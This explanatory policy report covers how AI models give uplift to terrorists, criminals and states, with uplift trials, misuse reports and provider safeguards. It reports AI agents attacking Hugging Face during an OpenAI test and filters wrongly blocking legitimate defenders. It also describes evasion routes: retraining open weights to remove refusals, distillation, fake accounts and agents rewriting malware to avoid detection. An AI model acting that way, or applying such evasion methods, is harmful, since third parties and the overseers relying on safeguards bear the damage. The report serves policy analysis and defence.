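# Standards to keep AI from helping rogue states and non-state groups, and their conflict with competitive interests

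## Who the rules are meant to stop, and how such actors get help from AI

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have written a growing number of rules to keep AI from helping terrorists, criminals and hostile states. That year a US executive order called for tests of whether AI lowers the barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies have since published safety policies, and California and the European Union have passed laws. The companies that write and obey these rules compete for customers, and the states compete for economic and military advantage. Nearly all of them endorse the aim but disagree over particular rules, because a given rule usually burdens some developers or countries more than others.

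The rules mainly concern frontier models, which are AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. A model is essentially a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters. Its developer produces them through training, in which specialised chips adjust the numbers repeatedly until the model performs well on vast amounts of text and other data. Anyone with the file and enough computing power can run the model. A developer can keep the file on its own machines and sell access to the model, or publish the file for anyone to download.

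### Uplift

Uplift is the extra ability to cause harm that someone gains from an AI system, compared with what they could do using other available tools. Suppose someone is assembling a flat-pack wardrobe from the printed instructions, and a friend who knows furniture helps by phone. The wardrobe goes up faster and straighter, but the uplift is only the improvement the friend made, because the instructions alone would have got the person most of the way. A carpenter would gain little from the call, and no advice could replace missing screws.

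Uplift is measured against what other tools already provide, so an alarming answer gives none if any search engine would also return it. The size of the gain also depends on which attacker the evaluator has in mind. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, warns that two laboratories that assume different attackers may seem to measure the same risk while using different baselines. For cyberattacks, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) expresses one part of uplift as a ratio. It multiplies attempts per attacker by the number of attackers, with AI, and divides the result by the same product without AI. A value of three would mean three times as many attempted attacks. The ratio rises if existing attackers work faster, and also if AI enables people to attack who could not before.

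### What different actors lack

How much AI can help depends on whether an actor lacks knowledge, skilled staff, money or materials. AI supplies knowledge directly and can replace skilled staff for some computer work, such as writing code or drafting plans. It doesn't supply money or materials, though it may advise on how to get them.

Lone individuals tend to lack all four. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), they gain mainly information and help with troubleshooting from AI, and remain limited by their own expertise and by the physical work. A crude attack doesn't require AI. Zhang puts the cost of the 2010 stabbing of the British politician Stephen Timms at $75 or less. AI matters more when a person's ambition exceeds their skill. *"Tell me how to make a bomb": Terrorist use of conversational AI*, from ICCT, a counter-terrorism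 research centre in The Hague, describes the case of a teenager arrested in Montreal on suspicion of planning a school attack. Police alleged that he had used AI in the possible planning.

Researchers disagree about how much a lack of hands-on skill holds such people back. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, think that safety assessments rely too heavily on this barrier, and point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build an explosive. Some individuals, such as a graduate microbiologist with a key to a university laboratory, already have knowledge and equipment. In Zhang's analysis, such a person would want AI more for help with planning than for instruction. Chan and colleagues treat such insiders as a separate danger because their position lets them bypass the checks that stop outsiders.

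Criminal gangs are more likely to have money and equipment. Zhang places the campaigns of Conti, a ransomware group, in the $1 million to $10 million range. Smaller gangs may lack people who know a particular target. In Zhang's example of a five-person group with rented infrastructure, a moderate budget and a deadline of about a week, AI would be most useful for researching victims and their weak points. Gangs can also learn without AI, and the baseline for measuring AI's help should include this. Drone attacks by Mexican cartels rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, and Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, attribute what has spread from war zones so far to human skill.

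Terrorist groups can pool what their members know, but most have little money. Nearly all of forty plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013 cost less than $50,000, according to figures that Zhang takes from earlier research and adjusts to 2026 prices. The attacks of 11 September 2001 cost about $900,000. The Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, an extreme exception, spent roughly $69 million on its programme to make the nerve agent sarin. Such groups are short of specialists and controlled materials. Kempkey and colleagues judge that AI-assisted planning will probably raise both the number of attempts and the share that succeed, but that physical barriers still limit the severity of attacks.

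Chan and colleagues expect states to gain proportionally less from AI than other actors because they start with more capability, though even a modest improvement could matter more in the hands of a government with specialist staff and advanced laboratories. Similarly, in the cyber model in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, attack volume grows most for amateur phishing and for data breaches by lone professionals, and falls for top-priority state espionage. Governments with some scientists and a limited budget fall between the strongest states and terrorist cells. Anthropic acknowledged in February 2026 that it could not confidently rule out that its model Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction.

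### Five routes to AI help

The cheapest route is to ask a hosted model, one that runs on its provider's computers, which takes an account and perhaps $20 a month. An al-Qaeda-aligned cell used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before the deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025, according to findings by the monitoring group Tech Against Terrorism reported in *AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026). The provider can block such use by training the model to refuse, filtering requests, checking identities, watching for suspicious patterns and closing accounts. Providers do this unevenly. Three in five models failed a terrorism safety test by Tech Against Terrorism, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*.

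An actor can instead use an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and alter. This takes some technical skill and suitable hardware, owned or rented. The developer cannot see how a downloaded copy is used, and the user can switch off external filters or retrain the model until it stops refusing requests. The developer can therefore prevent such misuse only before release, by testing the model and withholding the weights. A government could forbid publication. A website that distributes models can remove a file, but copies already downloaded stay in circulation.

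Theft gives an actor the weights of a model that the developer never published. RAND, a US research organisation, wrote in 2024 that stolen weights would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Stealing them is hard, though. A later RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts attackers into five tiers. The lowest is one person with a few days and up to $1,000. The middle tier covers criminal syndicates and well-resourced terrorist organisations with the equivalent of ten professionals, several months and up to $1 million. The highest is a leading state that commits a thousand people for years and up to $1 billion.

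The developer must block theft through computer security, staff vetting and limits on who can access the file. It may need a government's help against the two highest tiers, at least to protect the research know-how behind a model, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider harder to guard than weights. The actors who would gain most from AI are seldom able to steal it. Google DeepMind argues in its safety policy that people with low or medium resources would probably get the most uplift towards weapons of mass destruction, but are unlikely to pose a substantial threat of theft at the level of a criminal syndicate.

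Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. An actor sends a hosted model many questions and trains its own model on the answers, which gives that model some of the stronger one's ability. No file leaves the provider's computers. The provider can hinder this by limiting how much each account may ask and by looking for accounts that query in bulk, but each question on its own may look like ordinary use.

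The last route is to buy or rent chips and train one's own model. Zhang puts frontier training in the highest cost band, above $10 million, along with building a maximum-security biological laboratory. That cost rules out almost everyone except states and large companies. A small cluster of chips for altering an existing open-weight model costs far less, between $50,000 and $1 million. Chip makers, the cloud companies that rent out computing power, and governments that control exports can all block large purchases. Kyle Chan observes in *AI risks from non-state actors* that the US and Chinese governments have the most influence here because the most powerful computing clusters are in their countries. Cost is becoming less of a barrier, however. Between 2012 and 2023, the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months, according to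 Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. At that pace, the same result takes an eighth of the computing after two years.

A rule addressed to one of these blockers leaves the other routes open and puts the expense on that blocker. A malicious group can respond by looking for the least restrictive system available, which Kyle Chan calls "safety arbitrage."

### Who counts as hostile

Here, a hostile actor is a state or non-state group that a rule's writers want to deny dangerous help. Companies mostly describe such actors by their abilities, while governments more often name countries. In the safety policies of twelve developers, Zhang found phrases such as "low and moderate skill actors" (Meta) and one detailed description, from Magic, of an attacker with the talent of a computer science undergraduate, three months and $1 million of computing. Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker.

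The best-known name for such countries, "rogue state", is a political label for a government said to threaten others and defy international rules. Buchwald notes in *The Use of Force Against 'Rogue States'* that international law does not define the term. Successive US administrations have disagreed about the criteria and about which states meet them. According to Minnerop's *Rogue States* (2002), President Clinton first used the term in 1994, for countries such as Iran and Libya. His secretary of state replaced it with "states of concern" in June 2000, and the next administration brought it back. Other governments have used it in their own disputes, as when the president of Turkey applied it to Greece, a fellow NATO member, in 1999. The French article *À propos des Rogue States* concludes that the category changes with the interests of whoever uses it.

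The US list of state sponsors of terrorism, which dates from 1979, gives legal backing to the American label "rogue state". Listed states face export restrictions and a ban on financial transactions, and they can be sued in American courts. But the list is US law and binds no other government. Cuba came off it in 2015 and went back on a few years later, after relations with Washington had worsened. Minnerop records that France, Russia and China criticised the term "rogue state", largely because the United States was using it to justify a missile defence programme.

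One government's adversary may be another's partner. Kempkey and colleagues describe a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange knowledge about military uses of AI. Beijing would therefore have to act against a partner if it cooperated with an American rule denying chips or models to Iran, but not if it cooperated with a rule against a terrorist group. American and Chinese interests are closer on non-state groups. The Chinese scholar Zheng Lefeng, replying to Kyle Chan, writes that both countries have an incentive to keep third parties from misusing AI, and that neither has to restrain its own development to do so.

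### Standards, policies, accords and laws

The word "rule" covers four kinds of document, with different authors and different consequences for those who break them.

| Kind of rule | Who writes it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Technical standard | Specialists in a standards body or government agency, often with company engineers among them | Nothing by itself; a customer or regulator may reject a product that falls short |
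| Company policy | The company | Criticism from staff, customers and the public; the company can also rewrite the policy |
| Voluntary accord | The companies or governments that sign it | Loss of trust among the signatories; usually no court can enforce it |
| Law | A legislature, or an agency to which it has given the power | Fines, orders or prosecution, as far as that state's authority reaches |

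A duty can begin as a voluntary promise and later become law. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies signed a voluntary accord promising to publish how they would handle severe risks. Each then wrote its own policy, but Zhang thinks it is unclear whether those commitments would hold under pressure. California's law SB 53 now requires frontier developers to disclose their risk practices. BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a British think tank's briefing, contrasts voluntary frameworks with the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has had the power to enforce since 2 August 2026. Standards can also help companies and governments share information. One of them, STIX, provides a common vocabulary for describing attackers, so they can understand each other's warnings.

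### Two rivals and one rule

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, both want to stop a terrorist group from getting the help it seeks with a chemical weapon. Alder sells access to a hosted model and already checks its customers' identities. Birch publishes its model's weights and earns its money by helping hospitals and banks run the model on their own machines. A legislator proposes that any model able to help with such a weapon must stay on its provider's computers, behind an identity check.

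Alder can comply without losing a customer, but Birch would have to withdraw its product, and the hospitals that chose it so that patient records never leave the building might buy from Alder instead. Birch objects that the rule removes a competitor. Alder answers that nobody can cut the group off from a file it has already downloaded. Both are right, and each would have reason to take the same position even if it cared only about sales. Under a voluntary accord, Birch could decline to sign, and the group could use Birch's model whatever Alder did. A law would bind Birch only where it applies, and a developer abroad could publish a similar model and take Birch's customers.

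## How much AI helps hostile actors, and where a rule can draw the line

The case for the legislator's rule depends on how much Birch's model adds to what the terrorist group could do without it. If it adds little to what a search engine offers, the hospitals lose a useful product for almost no gain in safety. Researchers have run experiments to measure such added capability since 2023, and some companies now use the results to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards.

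### Comparing people with and without AI

In an uplift trial, researchers give the same task to two groups, one with access to an AI model and the other with only ordinary tools, usually the internet with AI features blocked. Ideally, the researchers assign people to the groups at random so that neither group starts with more skill. Graders then score the work without knowing which group produced it, and the researchers compare the results.

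Studies can report the gap between success rates with and without AI as a difference or a ratio. If 2 people in 100 succeed without AI and 4 in 100 succeed with it, the ratio is 2 and the difference is 2 percentage points. If 30 in 100 succeed without AI and 60 in 100 succeed with it, the ratio is still 2, but the difference is 30 percentage points. Someone writing a rule needs both figures and some idea of how many people would try the task.

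A gap between two small groups can also be due to chance, so researchers publish a range of values that fit the data. If the range for a ratio includes 1, the trial has not ruled out that AI made no difference.

### Written answers, attack plans and laboratory work

AI models do best on written questions. According to METR (2026), which tests AI models, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. But a model's score doesn't measure how much it would help a novice, who may not know what to ask or which answers to trust.

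In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of difficult biology questions, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could consult several AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. Experts had attempted four of the sets without AI, and the novices with AI scored higher than they did on three. The models often did better alone than the novices using them, which suggests that uplift could grow as people learn to use the same models well.

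Planning an attack takes more than correct answers, because the steps have to fit together. Early planning trials found little uplift. In a RAND trial that began in the summer of 2023, 15 teams planned a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet plus a language model, and there was no statistically significant difference in how workable their plans were. In January 2024 OpenAI reported a trial of GPT-4 with 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students. AI raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by 0.25, but neither gain was statistically significant. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports higher uplift in 2025, with a ratio of 2.53 in Anthropic's trial of Claude Opus 4. Zhang, Knight and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for having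 as few as 8 to 10 participants.

Gupta and colleagues, a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran a far larger trial of a model that was not yet on sale. They recruited 527 people with little scientific training and assigned each to a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear scenario. One group planned with the internet alone, another used the model from the start, and a third used it only to revise plans they had already made. Specialists scored every plan without knowing which group it came from. They rated the model's instruction as expert-level in 19% to 69% of the AI-assisted plans, depending on the type of weapon. Yet only the radiological plans improved enough to meet the team's criteria for material uplift, so expert-level instruction evidently does not always make a novice's plan much better than the internet would.

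Nobody in that trial had to carry out a plan. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site put 153 people with almost no laboratory experience into a working laboratory for eight weeks. They attempted, without being taught how, five tasks that stand in for the stages of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 77 of them had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off, while the other 76 had only the internet.

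Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. One more success in the AI group would have made the rates almost equal. Hong and colleagues had expected rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The AI group made more partial progress. It had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After the trial, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI might therefore lower the success rate by about a quarter or more than double it, though they put the probability of some gain at about 85%. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful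 than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show what careful handling looks like.

The trial supplied the equipment and materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain. On the other hand, participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and the AI models dated from mid-2025. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board, but had no authority over the trial's design.

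The ratios of 4.16 for written questions and 1.42 for bench work can both be right because they concern different obstacles. Chan and colleagues advise against comparing such estimates directly. They suggest measuring finding information, planning, troubleshooting, physical work and recovery from failure separately, and reporting results for each kind of user.

Long, rigorous trials also don't fit commercial release schedules, according to GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT*, which recommends running one every six months. The paper also calls for trials with experts, which would be harder to design. Experts may matter more, because they already have the manual skills that the novices at Active Site lacked.

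### What companies have caught

Records of misuse show what hostile actors try to do with AI, and the early ones described modest help. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that they had closed accounts used by five state-affiliated hacking groups, and OpenAI judged that its models offered such users little beyond what other tools could do. Google judged its own models similarly in January 2025.

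Later reports describe AI carrying out much of an attack itself. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a spying operation that the company detected that September and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that criminals, political activists and lone individuals were by then using AI in the same way.

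The 2026 report covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. In one, a group that Anthropic associates with Russian state espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and Europe. Its AI agents checked whether security products detected its malware and, if they did, rewrote the malware until it went undetected. In another, suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal collective that steals data and demands payment, went from one stolen credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. CyberScoop also describes a case in which Chinese undergraduates ran what it calls an "exploit foundry", and reports Anthropic's conclusion that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals.

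In the two best-documented cases, Russian intelligence and ShinyHunters were capable before they used Claude, so they gained mostly speed and scale. Anthropic's evidence about weaker attackers comes partly from a separate analysis of 832 accounts it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found that the ability to coordinate AI agents, rather than technical skill, now separated the dangerous users from the rest. Just over two thirds of the accounts had used AI to write malicious software, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

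The recorded biology cases involve scientists, not novices. *Anthropic report* (Gounder, 2026) counts five in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Some of them belonged to state-backed research groups, according to *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026). Such research may also have a legitimate purpose, so the cases do not establish that anyone intended to build a weapon. But they suggest that trials with undergraduates leave out some of the users who matter most.

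None of these reports can measure uplift the way a trial does. Anthropic defines uplift as the additional harm AI made possible, and judges it by the speed, scale and depth of an operation. But it cannot observe what the same attackers would have achieved without Claude. A provider also sees only the misuse it detects on its own service, so it cannot count attackers who run an open-weight model on their own machines. Anthropic describes its published cases as notable and novel rather than typical.

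Companies also have a commercial interest in how their misuse reports come across. A provider that publishes the misuse it has caught advertises its vigilance, and may strengthen the case for rules that suit hosted models. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* points out that Anthropic, in its 2026 report, also accuses two Chinese competitors, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models. These interests don't make the reported cases false, and Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July 2026. For most of the other details, however, outsiders have only Anthropic's account.

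### Mythos Preview and the defender's share

AI models' cybersecurity capabilities rose suddenly with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. Attackers need to find a flaw in software and then write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to take control. Earlier models could often find flaws but rarely exploit them. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts to exploit flaws in the Firefox browser. When the experiment was repeated with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

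Carlini and colleagues work at Anthropic, but a UK government body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), also tested the model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. No model had solved any of them before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network. Taking it over requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts, and Opus 4.6 in none.

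A month later, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and completed a second simulation that its predecessor had failed to complete (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). In November 2025, AISI had estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that pace, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack*.

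These tests compare one model with another, so they don't measure how much a particular attacker would gain. The simulated networks had no staff or software defending them, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. AISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended networks once it had access, but left open how it would perform against strong defences. The closest evidence of what an attacker would gain is anecdotal. Engineers at Anthropic with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and had a working exploit in the morning. Because they were engineers, the result may not apply to people with less technical skill. There was also no comparison with a similar group using only a search engine.

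A thousand runs against OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, cost Carlini and colleagues less than $20,000, which a criminal gang could afford. The runs uncovered several dozen problems, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

A company that searches its own software in this way can repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. Carlini and colleagues did not train the model specifically to write exploits. They attribute its skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning that also help it write repairs. They compare the model to fuzzers, programs that bombard software with random input until something breaks. Fuzzers first raised fears of more attacks and later became a standard tool of defence.

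But defenders can lose the advantage through delay. An attacker needs only one working exploit, while a defender must write a repair, test it and get every user to install it. When Carlini and colleagues published, developers had fully repaired fewer than 1% of the potential flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Carlini's team expects defenders to gain more in the long run but accepts that attackers could benefit first. Anthropic therefore gave the model to selected companies and open-source developers instead of releasing it generally. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) attributes that decision largely to the model's skill with exploits.

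The same reasoning makes a simple ban on models with dangerous cyber capability unattractive. A ban would also keep these models from people who repair software, and a rule that admitted only some defenders would give them an advantage over competitors who had to wait. By November 2026 Anthropic was selling one underlying model in two forms, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has cyber and biology safeguards and is open to all users, while organisations have to apply for Mythos.

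### From a score to a threshold

Company safety policies use capability thresholds to turn test results into decisions. Each threshold is an ability, such as helping a novice produce a known chemical weapon, and the policy lists the safeguards the company must have in place once a model reaches it.

In the Amazon trial, Gupta and colleagues set their criteria before collecting any data. Uplift counted as material only if the gain on at least one measure of a plan's quality was statistically significant and covered at least a tenth of the scale (10 points on a scale of 0 to 100). The gain also had to appear both in plans that people wrote with the model and in plans that they revised with it. The radiological results met these criteria. Amazon then trained the model to withhold the kinds of help that had improved the plans, and updated the filter that screens its conversations. When the team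 repeated the test, the model fell below the threshold.

Anthropic reversed the burden of proof for Claude Opus 4. Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in force in May 2025, it could release a model with ordinary safeguards only if the model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. The ratio of 2.53 in the planning trial made it harder to show that Opus 4 was that far away, though it did not prove that the model could help someone build a weapon. Zhang, Knight and colleagues name Anthropic's novice trials as a factor in the company's decision that month to activate its stricter level of protection, which includes filters on requests and answers and stronger defences against theft.

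A policy that applies when a company "cannot rule out" a risk protects the public when evidence is thin, but it lets the company decide how much doubt justifies acting. In a post on the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) concedes that its models now pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, though passing doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic calls this a "zone of ambiguity" and admits that its uncertainty leaves it with a weak case for asking other companies and governments to act.

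Its judgements have since become harder. In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5 could help with known chemical and biological weapons but did not reach the higher threshold, which concerns new ones. It called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. Weeks earlier, Anthropic (2026) had revised the definition of the higher threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". The revision may well have been an improvement, but a competitor would have reason to ask whether a company should redefine a threshold shortly before deciding whether its own new product meets it.

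Safeguards can also be too strict. In August 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Fable 5 to block about 85% fewer biology requests because too many of those it had blocked were harmless, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

Rivals can accept every measurement and still dispute the threshold. In the Amazon trial, the model also helped people improve the practical side of their chemical plans, but the improvement fell just short of the threshold. Amazon might have had to add safeguards for chemistry as well if the threshold had been lower, and might have released the model unchanged if it had been higher. Gupta and colleagues chose several of their other cut-offs after discussion with specialists, and a different panel could reasonably have chosen differently.

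The baseline is equally open to argument. A developer might want its model compared with a rival's open-weight model instead of with the internet, arguing that withholding its own achieves little if attackers can download one that is just as helpful. But suppose three companies release models in turn, each making a novice 1.3 times as likely to succeed as the previous model did, and a rule covers only models that make success more than 1.5 times as likely as the baseline does. With the previous model as the baseline, the rule would cover none of them, yet the last would make the novice about 2.2 times as likely to succeed as the internet alone. If the baseline were always the internet, the second company would be the first to come under the rule, and it could fairly object that it had added no more danger than the first.

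## Safeguards on hosted models and what they cost the provider

Most of the stronger safeguards that a threshold triggers on a hosted model run while people are using the model, so the provider can tighten or loosen them at any time. The provider can also lose business when they block a legitimate user.

### A request's path through the defences

The provider's first check comes when someone opens an account. An ordinary subscription needs little proof of identity. To get reduced restrictions on cybersecurity work from OpenAI, an individual must be at least 18, hold a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Such checks make it harder for a banned user to return under another name. Where they are weak, one operator can hold many accounts. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes the copying of advanced models through thousands of fake accounts.

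The request then has to get past the model's own training and a set of filters. In trained refusal, the developer adjusts the model's weights until it declines certain kinds of request. A filter, or classifier, is a separate, smaller AI system that checks requests and answers for dangerous content. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic's staff write rules about what is allowed and train the classifier on examples prepared from those rules. When the classifier flags a biology request to Claude Fable 5, the system passes the request to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, so the user still gets an answer, but a weaker one.

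OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compares the effects of filters and refusal training on requests for advanced hacking work, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of the requests with its filters on and 2.0% with the filters relaxed for vetted defenders. A version trained to refuse less completed 95.0%, so training did almost all the blocking for these requests. The filters matter more for milder requests that the model would otherwise answer, and as a second barrier if someone gets the model to comply with a request it would normally refuse.

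Some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, so automated systems also flag suspicious accounts for staff to examine. This requires the provider to keep records of what customers typed, which customers with confidential data dislike. Anthropic worked with more than 100 customers on a system that leaves the records in cloud storage the customer controls. Automated detection continues, but by default the customer does any human review. This arrangement suits a customer such as a bank whose account with the provider has been stolen, but it would do less to expose a customer who is the attacker.

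If the review confirms misuse, the provider can restrict or close the account. By then the user may have received some useful answers, so either step mainly limits further help.

None of these layers protects a model once its weights have been stolen, so providers encrypt the weights and restrict which employees and machines can reach them. After its agents attacked another company during a test in July 2026, OpenAI (2026) deactivated and encrypted an unreleased research model and barred its own researchers from using it. It also imposed stricter controls on its research computers, accepting slower research as a result. Customers notice a filter's mistakes at once but don't notice slower research.

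### Why most blocked requests are legitimate

Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical company that sells a hosted model, receives 10 million requests in a month, and that 100 of them are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of malicious requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate ones. (All these numbers are invented.) The filter stops 95 malicious requests, misses five, and blocks about 10,000 legitimate ones. About one in every 106 blocked requests is malicious.

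Statisticians call this the base-rate problem. Malicious requests are so rare that a filter that wrongly blocks even a tiny share of legitimate requests will block far more of them than malicious ones. A stricter filter makes the imbalance worse. If Alder chose one that caught 99% of malicious requests and wrongly blocked 1% of legitimate ones, it would stop four more malicious requests and block about 90,000 more legitimate ones.

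Those four might justify the disruption if they were steps towards a biological weapon, but hardly if they were fraudulent emails. Anthropic reasoned along these lines when it launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked. It expected many false alarms, and judged that the alternative was to hold back the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter.

The filter's errors fall repeatedly on the same legitimate customers, which limits how much it helps to look at accounts instead of single requests. A virologist or a security tester sets off the filter repeatedly because the work resembles an attacker's. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which scientists can make only by growing the pathogen they want to prevent. If the errors were random, a legitimate customer who sent Alder 20 requests would have only about a one in 5,000 chance of two wrongful blocks,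 and staff could concentrate on accounts with several.

The 10,000 blocked requests would therefore come disproportionately from professionals, who may be among Alder's better customers. A security firm that cannot rely on the model for a quarter of its work may move all of its work elsewhere, perhaps to a rival that filters less. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many defenders were meeting high refusal rates across frontier models, so switching hosted providers might not have helped them much.

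Safeguards can also lower a product's published test scores. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a coding test, Anthropic reports 60.9% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 55.8% for Claude Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards. Chance may explain part of the gap, but the tasks that set off Fable's safeguards went to older models instead. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 37.3%, so Anthropic could lose five points and still advertise a clear lead, but a provider level with its competitors would fall behind if it lost as much.

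A provider can reduce wrongful blocks by making its filter more accurate or by prohibiting less. Anthropic did both in Fable 5.1, whose cyber safeguards interrupt users of its coding tool about 60% less often than Fable 5's did. Part of the reduction came from a new rule that lets users search for software flaws but not write exploits. Two outside organisations tested the new cyber safeguards, and Anthropic says it has found no evidence of a critical way around them. For biology, the company announced how many fewer requests its August update would divert but not how many more harmful requests it would miss, if any, so outsiders cannot tell from the announcement whether the update reduced protection or by how much.

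Providers can also face criticism for hiding a safeguard. Fable 5 originally had hidden limits on helping people develop frontier language models. Anthropic apologised and made the limits visible after sharp criticism, including from AI safety experts, according to Fortune (2026). A hidden limit reveals less to someone probing for weaknesses, but a customer who gets a poor answer cannot tell whether the model is weak or the provider has restricted it. The limits on Fable 5 also covered work that could produce a competitor to Anthropic's models.

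### The defenders whom the filters stopped

Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's agents attacked, runs the best-known website for sharing AI models. Its staff had to work out what the intruders had done from a log of more than 17,000 events. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), they first sent the material to hosted frontier models, but the providers' filters blocked it because it was full of real attack commands. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, on the company's own machines and finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Using its own machines also kept the stolen passwords in the log from leaving the company.

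Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, described the episode to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026. According to *Clément Delangue tells UN Security Council open-source AI helps defenders* (Stanciuc, 2026), he said the safeguards on closed models could not distinguish defenders from attackers, and that his team had used Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the models that blocked his team were American. Hugging Face's July disclosure had not named the providers.

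Delangue has a commercial interest in this argument. His company depends on open models, and Chinese ones make up 41% of its downloads, according to *Hugging Face CEO* (Stan, 2026). Roytburg points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have the opposite interest, since both sell closed models and favour safety rules that a few well-funded companies could meet most easily. But Delangue is not the only source for the central fact, since OpenAI confirmed that Hugging Face had investigated with open models and admits that its own filters can block legitimate defensive work.

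In July, Hugging Face wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised other defenders to have a capable model of their own ready before an attack. At the Security Council, Delangue went further and argued that the world needs open-source AI more than ever to defend itself. The episode supports the July advice better than it supports Delangue's argument. Filters obstructed a defender whom the providers had not vetted, but one investigation cannot show whether open models help defenders more than they help attackers.

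### Wider access for vetted users

OpenAI responded by admitting Hugging Face to its programme for vetted defenders. Such programmes try to get around the base-rate problem by relaxing the filters only for people whose identity and work the provider has checked. Malicious users should be much rarer in this group, and wrongly blocking its members does more damage because their work is often urgent.

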